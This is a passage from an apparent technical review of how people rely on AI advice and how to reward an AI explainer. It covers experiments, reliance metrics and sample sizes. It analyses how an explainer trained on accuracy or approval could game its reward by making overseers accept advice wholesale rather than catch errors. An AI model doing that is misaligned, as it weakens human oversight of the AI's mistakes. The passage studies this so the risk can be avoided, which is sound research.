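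Schemmer and colleagues also examined how the highlights worked and found that they had no effect on trust. People who trusted the AI more had higher correct-acceptance rates and lower correct-rejection rates, by about the same amount (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05). So trust made people more willing to take advice without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The researchers attribute part of the gain in correct acceptance to greater confidence after seeing the explained advice. But in their table of averages, confidence rises more in the group without highlights, so either the table or the text must contain an error.

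The researchers suggest that people may have learned something about the task from the highlights. In their example, a child who has only seen big dogs mistakes a small one for a rat. The AI says it is a dog and highlights the face, and the child learns that dogs can be small. Such an explanation would raise correct acceptance by teaching the overseer something true. The experiment didn't test whether participants had learned anything, and the researchers propose that future studies have people do some cases unaided before and after.

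### Written explanations of used-car prices

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues also tested explanations in prose, which are closer to what a trained explainer would produce. Each participant judged whether each of 16 cars was reasonably priced or overpriced, and three automotive experts had determined the right answers. A language model, GPT-5.1, supplied the advice and the explanations, and its advice was correct for 12 of each participant's 16 cars.

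The researchers varied whether participants saw an explanation and whether they saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications in addition to the overall verdict. Each of the four combinations had 60 people. Participants gave no first answer, so the rates below are concurrent figures, not RAIR and RSR.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sum minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
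| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% | 0.099 |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% | 0.123 |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% | 0.117 |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% | 0.105 |

Explanations improved overall accuracy by 2.1 points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate verdicts. The combined effect was significant in a preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025). The researchers nonetheless warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice, but the researchers detected no difference between this effect and the effect on acceptance of wrong advice.

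The first of those two comparisons is closest to an ordinary explainer, and it supports the warning. Among people who saw only the overall verdict, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from about 68% to 72% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from about 44% to 40%. These changes almost cancel, but accuracy still went up because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

The separate verdicts produced nearly the same gain on right advice, but people caught significantly fewer of the AI's mistakes. The harm was concentrated in cases where the photo-based and specification-based verdicts agreed. In those cases, acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%.

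People with both the explanations and the separate verdicts were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people with neither. They accepted right advice 9.6 points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. Accepting more advice overall can account for nearly all of the 5.1-point gain in accuracy. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, a uniform 9-point rise in acceptance would have added 4.5 points, even if people were no better at telling right advice from wrong. A developer who rewarded accuracy on this task would therefore mostly be rewarding higher acceptance. Even the best group scored well below the 75% anyone could have reached by always following the AI.

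Mishra and colleagues think the explanations failed to improve discrimination because they described how the AI reached its verdict and added no further evidence about the car. A buyer who reads that the mileage justifies the price learns what the AI considered but gets no new way to check whether it was right.

However, the experiment can't rule out a modest improvement. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, from a pool of 16, and the researchers calculate that they could reliably detect only differences of 3.7 points or more in overall accuracy. Concurrent figures also understate changes in the underlying rates. Nobody measured how often people would have been right unaided, but suppose we guess 55%, the figure for the hotel reviews. By the equations in the previous section, the figures for explanations then imply that the correct-acceptance rate rose from 0.33 to 0.44 and the correct-rejection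 rate fell from 0.73 to 0.69. That is close to the hotel-review result, so the two experiments may agree better than their stated conclusions suggest. In both, correct acceptance probably rose by around 10 points and correct rejection fell by a few.

Experiments should therefore compare a trained explainer with an untrained explanation as well as with no explanation. A 10-point rise in correct acceptance would be unimpressive if highlighted words produced the same rise.

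### Accepting too much, or accepting the wrong things

Neither experiment shows how much room there was for improvement. Guo and colleagues addressed this by applying their framework to three earlier experiments, separating losses caused by the acceptance level from those caused by poor discrimination.

The most informative of the three is *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. One group saw no explanations, another saw an explanation for the AI's top answer, a third saw explanations for its top two answers, and a fourth saw one or two explanations depending on how confident the AI was. In every group, people with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly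 improve their performance. People with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues confirm that participants accepted the AI's answers more often than an ideal chooser would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the AI's answers. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. On this task, an explainer that only made people more sceptical of the AI's answers in general would barely improve their performance.

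The main calculation may overstate the discrimination loss because it uses the upper bound on the ideal chooser's score, but Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions also held with the lower bound. They suggest that explanations should show people when the AI tends to be right, as well as how it reached its answer.

Their reanalysis of a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan shows the opposite situation. The task was again to spot fake hotel reviews, but the AI was far better at it than the participants. Always following the AI would have been more accurate than what participants did in every group, and knowing exactly when to follow it would have improved on that only slightly, so no explanation could have helped much by improving discrimination on these cases. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. This made their experiment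 much better at detecting discrimination, but their participants received far more bad advice than real users of the same classifier would.

Lai and Tan also compared highlighted words with a plain statement of the AI's accuracy. Both groups lost about the same amount through their acceptance level, but the group shown the accuracy figure lost less through poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the figure helped people see where the AI was better than they were. This is slightly odd, since the figure is the same for every review and can't show which verdicts are wrong. Perhaps it helped people save their overrides for the reviews they felt surest about.

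The third reanalysis used a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own prediction first. Those who predicted first had acceptance levels closer to the ideal, but their discrimination was slightly worse. Asking for a first answer therefore seems to have changed how much advice people took more than how well they chose which advice to take.

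### Sources people can check

If explanations fail because they give people nothing to check, adding something checkable should help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search tool built on language models. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without clickable sources.

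Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as one would expect from greater willingness. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and decreased reliance on wrong ones. A uniform change in acceptance could not produce this result, so the sources must have improved discrimination.

The explanation and the sources similarly increased participants' confidence in their answers and how well justified they thought the response was. A developer who trained on approval or confidence would have had little reason to prefer sources, even though only sources helped participants reject wrong answers.

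Kim and colleagues chose this feature after watching 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Some looked for sources to verify details, and some lost confidence when the model contradicted itself. In the main experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictory statements. People relied on these wrong answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with no explanation. Visible flaws in an explanation can therefore help an overseer avoid relying on a wrong answer.

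This is weaker evidence than the result for sources. The researchers did not insert the inconsistencies themselves, so the three explanations may have differed from the other nine in other ways. The comparison also involves only wrong answers. If people react the same way to a contradiction in the explanation of a right answer, inconsistencies improve discrimination only to the extent that they are more common when the AI is wrong. Training an explainer to write fluent, coherent text would also tend to remove this warning sign without correcting the wrong answer.

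### Explanations that adapt to trust

Another approach is to match the explanation to the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants worked through 30 problems each, answering before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Groups of 30 members of the public answered school science questions, and groups of 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions.

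Trust strongly predicted whether people accepted the AI's answers. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI add an argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8.

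The researchers measured the two errors separately and added them together. On the science questions, which had two options, the balanced score is one minus this total. Arguments for the AI's answer cut the total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and reasons for doubt cut it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. Using both interventions worked better than using either alone. When the researchers also tried the approach on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1, the total at moments of low or high trust fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the balanced score rose from 0.165 to 0.318.

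This large improvement is by definition an improvement in discrimination, but it doesn't show that people became better at judging advice. Consider an overseer with a constant d′ of 1. They might accept 31% of right advice and 7% of wrong advice when distrustful, and 93% and 69% when trusting. The balanced score is 0.24 in both states. If an explanation moves them to a neutral threshold, they accept 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice. The score rises to 0.38, although their ability hasn't changed, because extreme thresholds lower the score. The intervention may have worked in the same way, by making distrustful people less dismissive and trusting people less credulous.

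The way the researchers produced the explanations makes this more plausible. For the simulated AI, they instructed GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each option whether or not it judged that option correct, so wrong answers got supporting arguments just as right ones did. With Llama, the text carried more information. Llama attempted each question ten times, and the reasons for doubt came from an attempt that had reached the other answer. Trusting users therefore saw a counter-argument only when Llama's attempts disagreed, which may have helped them recognise its weaker answers.

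Showing the same type of explanation every time was less effective. Always showing supporting arguments lowered the doctors' accuracy and, in one version of the science task, made distrustful people reject even more correct advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stopped believing the arguments after seeing too many misleading ones. An explainer that writes an explanation for every case could have the same problem, and an experiment that shows each person only one explanation would not reveal it.

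The researchers also tested delays without any new information. Making trusting users wait ten seconds before answering reduced their errors. Showing distrustful users a message that the AI was thinking did not help. At least when the advice is wrong, some of the benefit of an explanation may come from slowing people down, so a trained explainer needs to be compared with a pause as long as its text takes to read.

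These results depend on few people. The main analysis pools decisions, so someone who distrusts the AI throughout contributes many low-trust decisions. When Srinivasan and Thomason instead calculated rates for each person, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust decisions to measure one error, and fewer than five with enough to measure the total. The explanations may also have changed people's later trust, so the low-trust moments being compared may not have been alike across groups.

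Outside an experiment, the AI would seldom have trust ratings, so the researchers tried to predict them from each session's history, including how often the AI had been right. The best method's predictions correlated with reported trust in new sessions at only 0.51, and no method was good at identifying the moments of very low or very high trust when the explanations were supposed to change.

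## Turning the two components into a reward, and what each version pays for blanket deference

In most of the experiments so far, explanations changed how much advice people accepted more than they changed which advice people accepted. An explainer in training is likely to learn to increase acceptance overall, because sounding convincing is easier than finding a fact that exposes a mistake. Before choosing a reward, a developer should therefore work out how highly it would score an explainer that only made overseers more willing to accept advice.

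### What a push towards acceptance earns

Consider only the cases in which the overseer's first answer differs from the AI's, on a question with two options, so that exactly one of them is right. Write q for the share of these disagreements in which the AI is right. Suppose the overseer can't tell right advice from wrong and accepts a share a of both. The correct-acceptance rate is then a, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − a. Three possible rewards come to:

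$$\text{acceptance} = a$$

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)(1-a) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a$$

$$\text{balanced score} = a + (1-a) - 1 = 0$$

The slope of each line is the change in the explainer's reward per unit of extra acceptance. It is 1 for the acceptance reward, 2q − 1 for accuracy and 0 for the balanced score.

The AI was right in 270 of its 340 disagreements with the overseer who judged 1,000 hotel reviews, so q is 0.79 and the accuracy slope is 0.59. If an explanation raises this overseer's acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice by ten percentage points, the overseer gains 27 right decisions and loses 7, which raises accuracy over the 1,000 reviews by two points. The overseer's existing discrimination doesn't affect the slopes as long as both acceptance rates rise by the same number of points.

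If the AI is right in exactly half of the disagreements, accuracy also has a slope of zero. If it is right in fewer than half, which happens when overseers are better at the task than the AI, accuracy rewards the explainer for making people reject everything.

### Equal accuracy, opposite behaviour

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same accuracy line, as their Proposition 3, within a wider account of how acceptance limits accuracy. They count all the advice an overseer sees in the concurrent set-up, not only disagreements, but the algebra is the same if q stands for the share of all advice that is right. At any acceptance level, accuracy can fall anywhere within a range. Their formula for it has three parts, which reduce to:

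$$|a-(1-q)| \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1-|a-q|$$

An overseer reaches the upper limit on accuracy by accepting all the right advice before any wrong advice, and the lower limit by accepting all the wrong advice first. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the overseer accepts 70% of its advice, accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%. An overseer who can't tell right advice from wrong would average 58%.

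The range narrows as the AI improves, which brings an accuracy reward closer to an acceptance reward. If the AI is always right, the range shrinks to a line where accuracy equals the acceptance rate. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an overseer who accepts less than 80% of its advice can't be more accurate than the AI alone, however well they choose which advice to accept.

Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary overseer who accepts half the advice of an AI that is right 70% of the time. The overseer accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, so their decisions are correct half the time. One intervention lowers acceptance to 30%, another raises it to 90%, and both raise accuracy to 60%. Out of every 100 pieces of advice, the overseer accepts 30 of the 70 right ones and rejects all 30 wrong ones after the first intervention. After the second, they accept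 60 of the right ones and all 30 wrong ones.

An accuracy reward would be the same for both. The share of right advice accepted plus the share of wrong advice rejected, minus one, is 0.43 after the first intervention and −0.14 after the second. The second overseer would have been more accurate accepting 90% of the advice at random, which gives an accuracy of 66%.

Real overseers can come close to this. In a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyse, one group accepted 86% of the advice from an AI that was right 67% of the time. Its members were right in 61.5% of cases, slightly less than the 62.5% they would have averaged by accepting the same share of advice at random. On the reanalysed figures, they accepted 85% of right advice and 87% of wrong advice.

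Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a measure of reliance quality, Q, which is 0 at the bottom of the range and 1 at the top. Q would be a biased reward for discrimination because it depends on the acceptance level even when the overseer accepts at random. In that case, Q equals q when acceptance is low and 1 − q when it is high. If the AI is right 70% of the time, Q is 0.7 for accepting 30% of advice or less and 0.3 for accepting 70% or more. An explainer trained on Q could therefore get a higher reward by making people reject nearly everything.

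### Other ways to combine the two rates

Multiplying the correct-acceptance rate by the correct-rejection rate gives zero for an overseer who accepts everything or nothing, but it rewards accepting advice at random. An overseer who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, a, scores a(1 − a), which peaks at 0.25 when they accept half of all advice. Some overseers who can partly tell right advice from wrong score less than that. For example, one who accepts 95% of right advice and rejects 25% of wrong advice has a positive balanced score (0.20) but a product of only 0.24.

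*Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary on medical tests, gives an identity that explains the problem. It concerns the Youden index, which has the same form as the balanced score. In terms of reliance:

$$\text{balanced score} = \text{RAIR}\times\text{RSR} \;-\; (1-\text{RAIR})(1-\text{RSR})$$

If an overseer accepts at random, the two products are equal and cancel out. A reward that uses only the first product still includes the part an overseer could get by chance.

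The minimum of the two rates also peaks when the overseer accepts half of all advice, and it gives a stronger incentive to reach that point. As long as the correct-acceptance rate is the lower of the two, each extra point of acceptance raises the minimum by a full point, just as it would raise the acceptance reward. Real overseers are often in this position. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people without highlighted words accepted 29.6% of right advice and rejected 71.9% of wrong advice. An explainer that raised their acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 21 percentage points would lift the minimum from 0.30 to 0.51 and the product from 0.21 to 0.26, but leave the balanced score unchanged.

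Taking logarithms has a related effect. Shu and colleagues set the reward for an explanation at 1 plus the logarithm of the predicted probability that a reader decides correctly, with a floor of −5. This heavily punishes an explanation that would leave nearly every reader wrong. Suppose a developer used the same reward for explanations of advice, where a share q of the advice is right, and an explanation made overseers accept with probability a whether the advice was right or wrong. Ignoring the floor, the average reward would be 1 + q ln a + (1 − q) ln(1 − a), which is highest when a equals q. With q at 79%, an explainer that couldn't improve discrimination could still increase its reward by moving overseers' acceptance rate to 79%, but not beyond. Shu and colleagues leave a comparison with the plain probability to future work.

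A theorem about probability forecasts suggests that using logarithms can't avoid this. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe, and the logarithmic rule is proper. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, proves that for a wide class of measures, no proper rule gives every unskilled forecaster the same score. Although the theorem isn't about reliance, it matches what happens here, where an overseer with no discrimination gets a higher logarithmic reward if their acceptance level matches q.

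Schoeffer and colleagues suggest F-scores for cases where one error is worse than the other. An F-score combines precision, here the share of accepted advice that is right, with recall, the share of right advice that the overseer accepts. The usual version, F1, weights them equally, while F0.5 gives precision more weight, which is meant to treat accepting wrong advice as the worse error. But if an overseer accepts at random, precision is always q and recall is a, so both scores rise with acceptance. Neither score directly rewards rejecting wrong advice.

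The table below compares these rewards on the 340 disagreements. The last column shows the rewards for the overseer with a correct-acceptance rate of 0.60 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.70.

| Reward | Reject all | Accept half at random | Accept all | Overseer with some discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance level | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
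| Average with RAIR counted twice | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| F0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Balanced score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Under each of the first five rewards, an overseer who accepts everything beats the one who can partly tell right advice from wrong.

### Why equal weights matter

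The third row of the table is a weighted sum. If a reward multiplies the correct-acceptance rate by w and the correct-rejection rate by v, its slope is w − v, so unequal weights reward the explainer for pushing overseers in one direction. Accuracy is also a weighted sum, with weights q and 1 − q. A developer might reasonably want to count correct acceptance double because overseers in a pilot study rejected too often, but this would reward the explainer for blanket deference.

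Weather forecasters reached the same conclusion about their own scores, where the counterpart of the balanced score is the Peirce skill score, from 1884. *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) describes a 1992 proof by Gandin and Murphy about scores that add up fixed amounts for hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives, where the amounts may depend only on how common the event is. Among these scores, only the Peirce score and linear functions of it give every random or constant forecaster the same expected result. Under a score without this property, a forecaster with some skill can rank below one who guesses, and may even score higher by ignoring the physics and guessing at whatever rate scores best.

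John Park Finley's tornado forecasts are the classic example of accuracy being misleading for rare events. In the spring of 1884, Finley made 2,803 predictions for the United States east of the Rockies, and more than 96% were correct. Ebert and Milne (2021) recount in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast-verification* that critics soon pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. But Finley did have skill. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised only 72 false alarms on the 2,752 occasions without one. His Peirce score was 0.52, while predicting "no tornado" every time scores zero. Ebert and Milne favour the Peirce score for rare and severe events, because accuracy rewards never giving a warning when events are rare. Wrong advice from a good AI can also be rare and severe, and an overseer who accepts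 all of the AI's advice is like a forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado warnings came true, and a critic complained in 1885 that Peirce's method gave this very little weight. The balanced score has a similar weakness, because it penalizes overseers only lightly for rejecting too much. The overseer in the table rejected the AI's advice 157 times and was right to do so only 49 times.

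Even with Gandin and Murphy's result, a forecaster with some skill may still be able to raise an equitable score by forecasting the event more or less often, as Hogan and colleagues warn. The balanced score has this loophole. It doesn't change when both acceptance rates rise by the same number of points, but a change in an overseer's willingness to accept advice rarely moves both rates equally. If an explanation persuaded our overseer to accept a random half of the advice they had been rejecting, the balanced score would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. If it instead made them lower their threshold, so that they accepted the most believable of the rejected advice, the score could rise or fall, depending on where the threshold had been.

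Very reluctant overseers have the most to gain. Under the bell-curve model, moving the people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets to a neutral threshold would raise their balanced score from 0.14 to 0.17 without any improvement in their judgement. The balanced score therefore gives the explainer some reward for increasing acceptance up to the neutral point, but reduces its reward for any increase beyond that.

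### When deference is the accurate policy

The neutral point can be a poor threshold when the overseer has limited discrimination and the AI is good. The overseer of the 1,000 reviews has a sensitivity (d′) of 0.78. The table below shows the effect of changing only the threshold while sensitivity stays fixed. The final column includes the 30 reviews that the overseer and the AI both got wrong at the start.

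| Threshold | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Balanced score | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 21 | 108 | 0.300 | 159 |
| Neutral | 24 | 94 | 0.302 | 149 |
| Most accurate | 64 | 5 | 0.072 | 98 |
| Accept everything | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The most accurate threshold leads to only two fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 than accepting everything, so a reward for the best decisions can favor something close to blanket deference. The threshold with the highest balanced score leads to about 50 more wrong decisions per 1,000 than either of these, so a reward that gives no credit for blanket deference can favor worse decisions.

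The case for accuracy is that people use an adviser to get decisions right. If misjudging a hotel review does the same harm in either direction, it is hard to defend making 50 more mistakes to look discerning. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* would count the neutral threshold as a large reliance loss.

Checking advice also takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model an overseer who chooses between accepting the advice and working out the answer. If the work costs λ, a right answer gains γ and a wrong one loses β, it pays to accept whenever

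$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

where the two probabilities are the AI's and the overseer's chances of being right. If the work costs a tenth of the difference between a right and a wrong answer, a rational overseer will accept advice even from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less likely to be right than they are. Holstein and colleagues treat this as a cause of over-reliance, because decisions get worse. From the overseer's own point of view, it may just be a sensible use of time.

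The balanced score makes sense if the overseer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because an overseer who catches six of 70 is hardly doing that job. Getting people to accept nearly everything doesn't require a trained explainer. A developer could tell them to, or remove the human step, and get only two fewer decisions right per 1,000. An explainer could help overseers tell right advice from wrong, but an accuracy reward gives little credit for that. In this example, raising both rates by ten points would improve accuracy by 3.4 points, while moving the threshold to its most accurate position would improve it by 6.1. An explainer trained on accuracy would probably learn to move the threshold first. After that, it would have to overcome the overseer's strong and well-founded habit of accepting.

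The second case seems stronger for deciding what to train an explainer on, and the first for deciding how much advice people should accept. A developer can make these decisions separately, by training the explainer for discrimination and setting the acceptance level by simpler means, such as telling overseers how often the AI is right. But an explainer trained on the balanced score would push overseers away from that level. If they started at the most accurate threshold, the explainer could raise the score from 0.07 to 0.30 just by making them more sceptical.

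Rewarding d′ directly would remove this conflict, since d′ doesn't change when only the threshold moves. However, d′ relies on the bell-curve assumption, becomes infinite when a rate reaches 0 or 1, and doesn't split into a separate reward for each decision.

### What the two errors cost

The dilemma partly disappears when the two errors do different amounts of harm. Compared with the most accurate threshold, the neutral one prevents 39 acceptances of wrong advice but causes 90 more rejections of right advice. It is therefore the better of the two whenever accepting wrong advice does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That might well be true in screening for a dangerous disease, if the AI's typical mistake is to call a sick patient healthy, but it might not be true for a shop choosing which reviews to display.

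More generally, let k be the harm of accepting wrong advice divided by the harm of rejecting right advice. A reward based on total harm has a slope of q − (1 − q)k, which is zero only when k = q/(1 − q), or 3.9 for the 340 disagreements. The reward encourages blanket deference when k is lower and blanket rejection when k is higher, and blanket rejection is just as easy for an explainer to learn and just as uninformative.

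The balanced score builds in exactly this ratio. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves the equivalent result for medical tests. Smits shows that Youden's index treats both errors as equally undesirable only when half the people tested have the disease, though Youden had presented it without this condition. If a quarter have it, missing one sick person counts as much as three false alarms, and if three quarters have it, the ratio is reversed. Smits doubts that doctors' values change in this way, since an oncologist would hardly care less about missed lung cancers in men because men get the disease more often.

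For reliance, the hidden ratio grows as the AI improves, from 9 when q is 0.90 to 19 when q is 0.95. A developer who uses the balanced score at q = 0.95 therefore treats accepting one wrong verdict as being as bad as rejecting 19 right ones, perhaps without noticing. A safety reviewer may want that weighting, but the developer should choose it deliberately. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* says similarly of medical tests that clinicians should decide which error matters more, rather than leaving it to statistics.

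The best acceptance level can also vary from case to case. Holstein and colleagues found this when they paid overseers, not an explainer, to rely less on AI. They asked 180 people to classify distorted photographs, either by accepting the AI's answer or by working out their own. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had worked it out themselves. A third also earned 3 pence for each right answer, but got a bonus of 6 pence for working it out themselves only when the AI's confidence was low.

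| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted where the AI was stronger | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people were stronger | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus worked like a payment for blanket rejection, reducing acceptance even where the AI was the better judge. Some of that reduction wasn't real, because people chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer. The rate of this was 45% with the flat bonus, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these people must have agreed with the AI, but others said they did it for the money.

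The differences in overall accuracy are weak evidence. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, with t statistics of 5 and 6, but a standardised difference of 0.1 between groups of 60 people would normally give a t statistic of about 0.5. Their weighted analysis probably overstates the precision. The fall in acceptance was more than ten times larger in standardised terms and is much easier to believe.

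### A reward for each decision

The balanced score is a property of many decisions, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. For every disagreement, the developer can give the explainer

$$r = \begin{cases} 1/q & \text{if the advice was right and the overseer accepted it}\\ 1/(1-q) & \text{if the advice was wrong and the overseer rejected it}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The balanced score is the average of r minus one. With q at 0.79, the reward is 1.26 for a correct acceptance and 4.86 for a correct rejection. The overseer in the example made 162 correct acceptances and 49 correct rejections in 340 disagreements, so the average is 1.30 and the balanced score is 0.30, as before. Cases where the overseer and the AI initially agreed receive no reward.

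Some training procedures would cancel these weights. Shu and colleagues' procedure compares the rewards for eight explanations of the same case with their average, then divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. All eight explanations concern the same piece of advice and so carry the same weight, which the division removes. Correct rejections would then count no more than correct acceptances. Because correct advice is more common than wrong advice, the explainer would again gain by raising acceptance, much as it would under an accuracy reward.

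Developers can avoid this by applying the weights after the division. They can also drop the weights and choose training cases so that the AI is right in half of the disagreements, which gives plain accuracy a slope of zero. Shu and colleagues similarly used equal numbers of human-written and AI-written training texts, so an explainer that nudged every reader towards the verdict "human" would have gained no accuracy.

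Weights also go out of date. Suppose the developer calculates them from an old value, q₀, and the true share is now q. The slope becomes

$$\frac{q}{q_0} - \frac{1-q}{1-q_0} = \frac{q-q_0}{q_0(1-q_0)}$$

If q rises to 0.90 while the weights are still set for 0.79, the slope is about 0.65. An explainer that gets overseers who reject everything to accept everything would then gain 57% of the reward it could gain by making their judgement perfect. If q falls to 0.70 instead, the slope is about −0.58, and the explainer gets more reward for making overseers reject everything than for making them accept everything.

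Changes of this size can easily happen. With overseers who are right 70% of the time, q reaches 0.90 when the AI's accuracy improves from 90% to about 95.5%. It also reaches 0.90 if the AI stays at 90% and the developer recruits overseers who are right only half the time. If overseers instead become as accurate as the AI, q falls to 0.50. An explainer that succeeds in teaching people the task could therefore make its own reward out of date. Recalculating q regularly from recent decisions would fix this, although an estimate based on few decisions will be noisy.

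Even up-to-date weights only remove the reward for pushing equally hard whether the advice is right or wrong. An explainer that can guess which advice is wrong can still earn the reward by pushing selectively.

### Choosing a reward

The choice depends mainly on how often the AI is right when it and the overseer disagree, how much worse one error is than the other (the harm ratio), and whether the aim is to get the most from the present team or to improve people's ability to judge advice. Smits argues that the harm ratio needn't be exact, because a rough idea of which error matters more is enough. For medical tests in early development, when nobody yet knows how much harm each error does, Smits recommends measuring how well the test separates sick from healthy people and choosing the threshold later. The same approach makes sense for an explainer that a developer hopes to use in several settings.

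| Situation | Suitable reward | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right in about half of disagreements, and the errors are equally harmful | Accuracy or the balanced score, which are then nearly equivalent | A later change in q |
| The AI is usually right, the errors are equally harmful, and only the number of right decisions matters | Accuracy, compared with a rule of always accepting | The explainer may add little beyond blanket deference |
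| Accepting wrong advice is worse by a factor of about q/(1 − q) | Balanced score | The factor it assumes rises as the AI improves |
| The harm ratio is known and clearly different from q/(1 − q) | Total harm, with discrimination reported separately | Blanket deference if the ratio is lower, blanket rejection if it is higher |
| The harm ratio is unknown, or the aim is to help people catch the AI's mistakes | Balanced score, with the acceptance level set and monitored separately | The explainer may push overseers towards a neutral threshold |

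## Estimating the components from few decisions

The balanced score gives correct rejection the same weight as correct acceptance, but there is usually far less data on correct rejection. A decision counts towards the correct-rejection rate (RSR) only if the AI is wrong and the overseer was initially right. In the example of 1,000 hotel reviews, 70 decisions meet that condition, while 270 count towards the correct-acceptance rate (RAIR). If the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, only 14 decisions count towards RSR and 294 towards RAIR. It therefore becomes harder to measure whether an explainer helps people catch the AI's remaining mistakes as the AI improves.

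### How many decisions it takes

The standard error of an estimated rate is the typical size of its sampling error. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With an RSR of 0.70, this gives a standard error of 0.055 for 70 cases and 0.12 for 14. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so with 14 cases it runs from 0.46 to 0.94, which means the overseer might be accepting about half of the AI's mistakes or catching nearly all of them.

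Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 323 cases (1.96² × 0.21 / 0.05²). Collecting that many cases takes about 4,600 decisions when the AI is right 90% of the time, and about 23,000 when it is right 98% of the time. Shu and colleagues needed four months and 2,452 volunteers to collect about 21,000 decisions.

Comparing two explainers takes more data because both estimates are noisy. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in RSR from 0.70 to 0.80 at the 5% significance level requires about 290 cases per explainer, or roughly 21,000 decisions at 98% AI accuracy. Detecting a rise to only 0.75 requires about 1,250 cases per explainer, or about 89,000 decisions.

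Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that every decision is independent. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, each participant saw eight wrong verdicts. If people's initial answers were right on about 55% of them, a group of 100 supplied about 440 cases. The formula then gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, but Schemmer and colleagues report about 3. So the 440 cases carried roughly as much information as 220 independent ones, probably because some people reject much more advice than others.

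Some measures have larger denominators, which helps when cases are few. Accuracy with initial disagreement, which He and colleagues report, uses all 340 disagreements in the example and has a standard error of only 0.026. But like any form of accuracy, it rewards blanket deference when the AI is usually right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gains cases differently, by counting it as good self-reliance when a person declines advice that would have "worsened or failed to improve" their performance. On a multiple-choice question, that can include people who keep their own wrong answer.

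### Pooling before dividing

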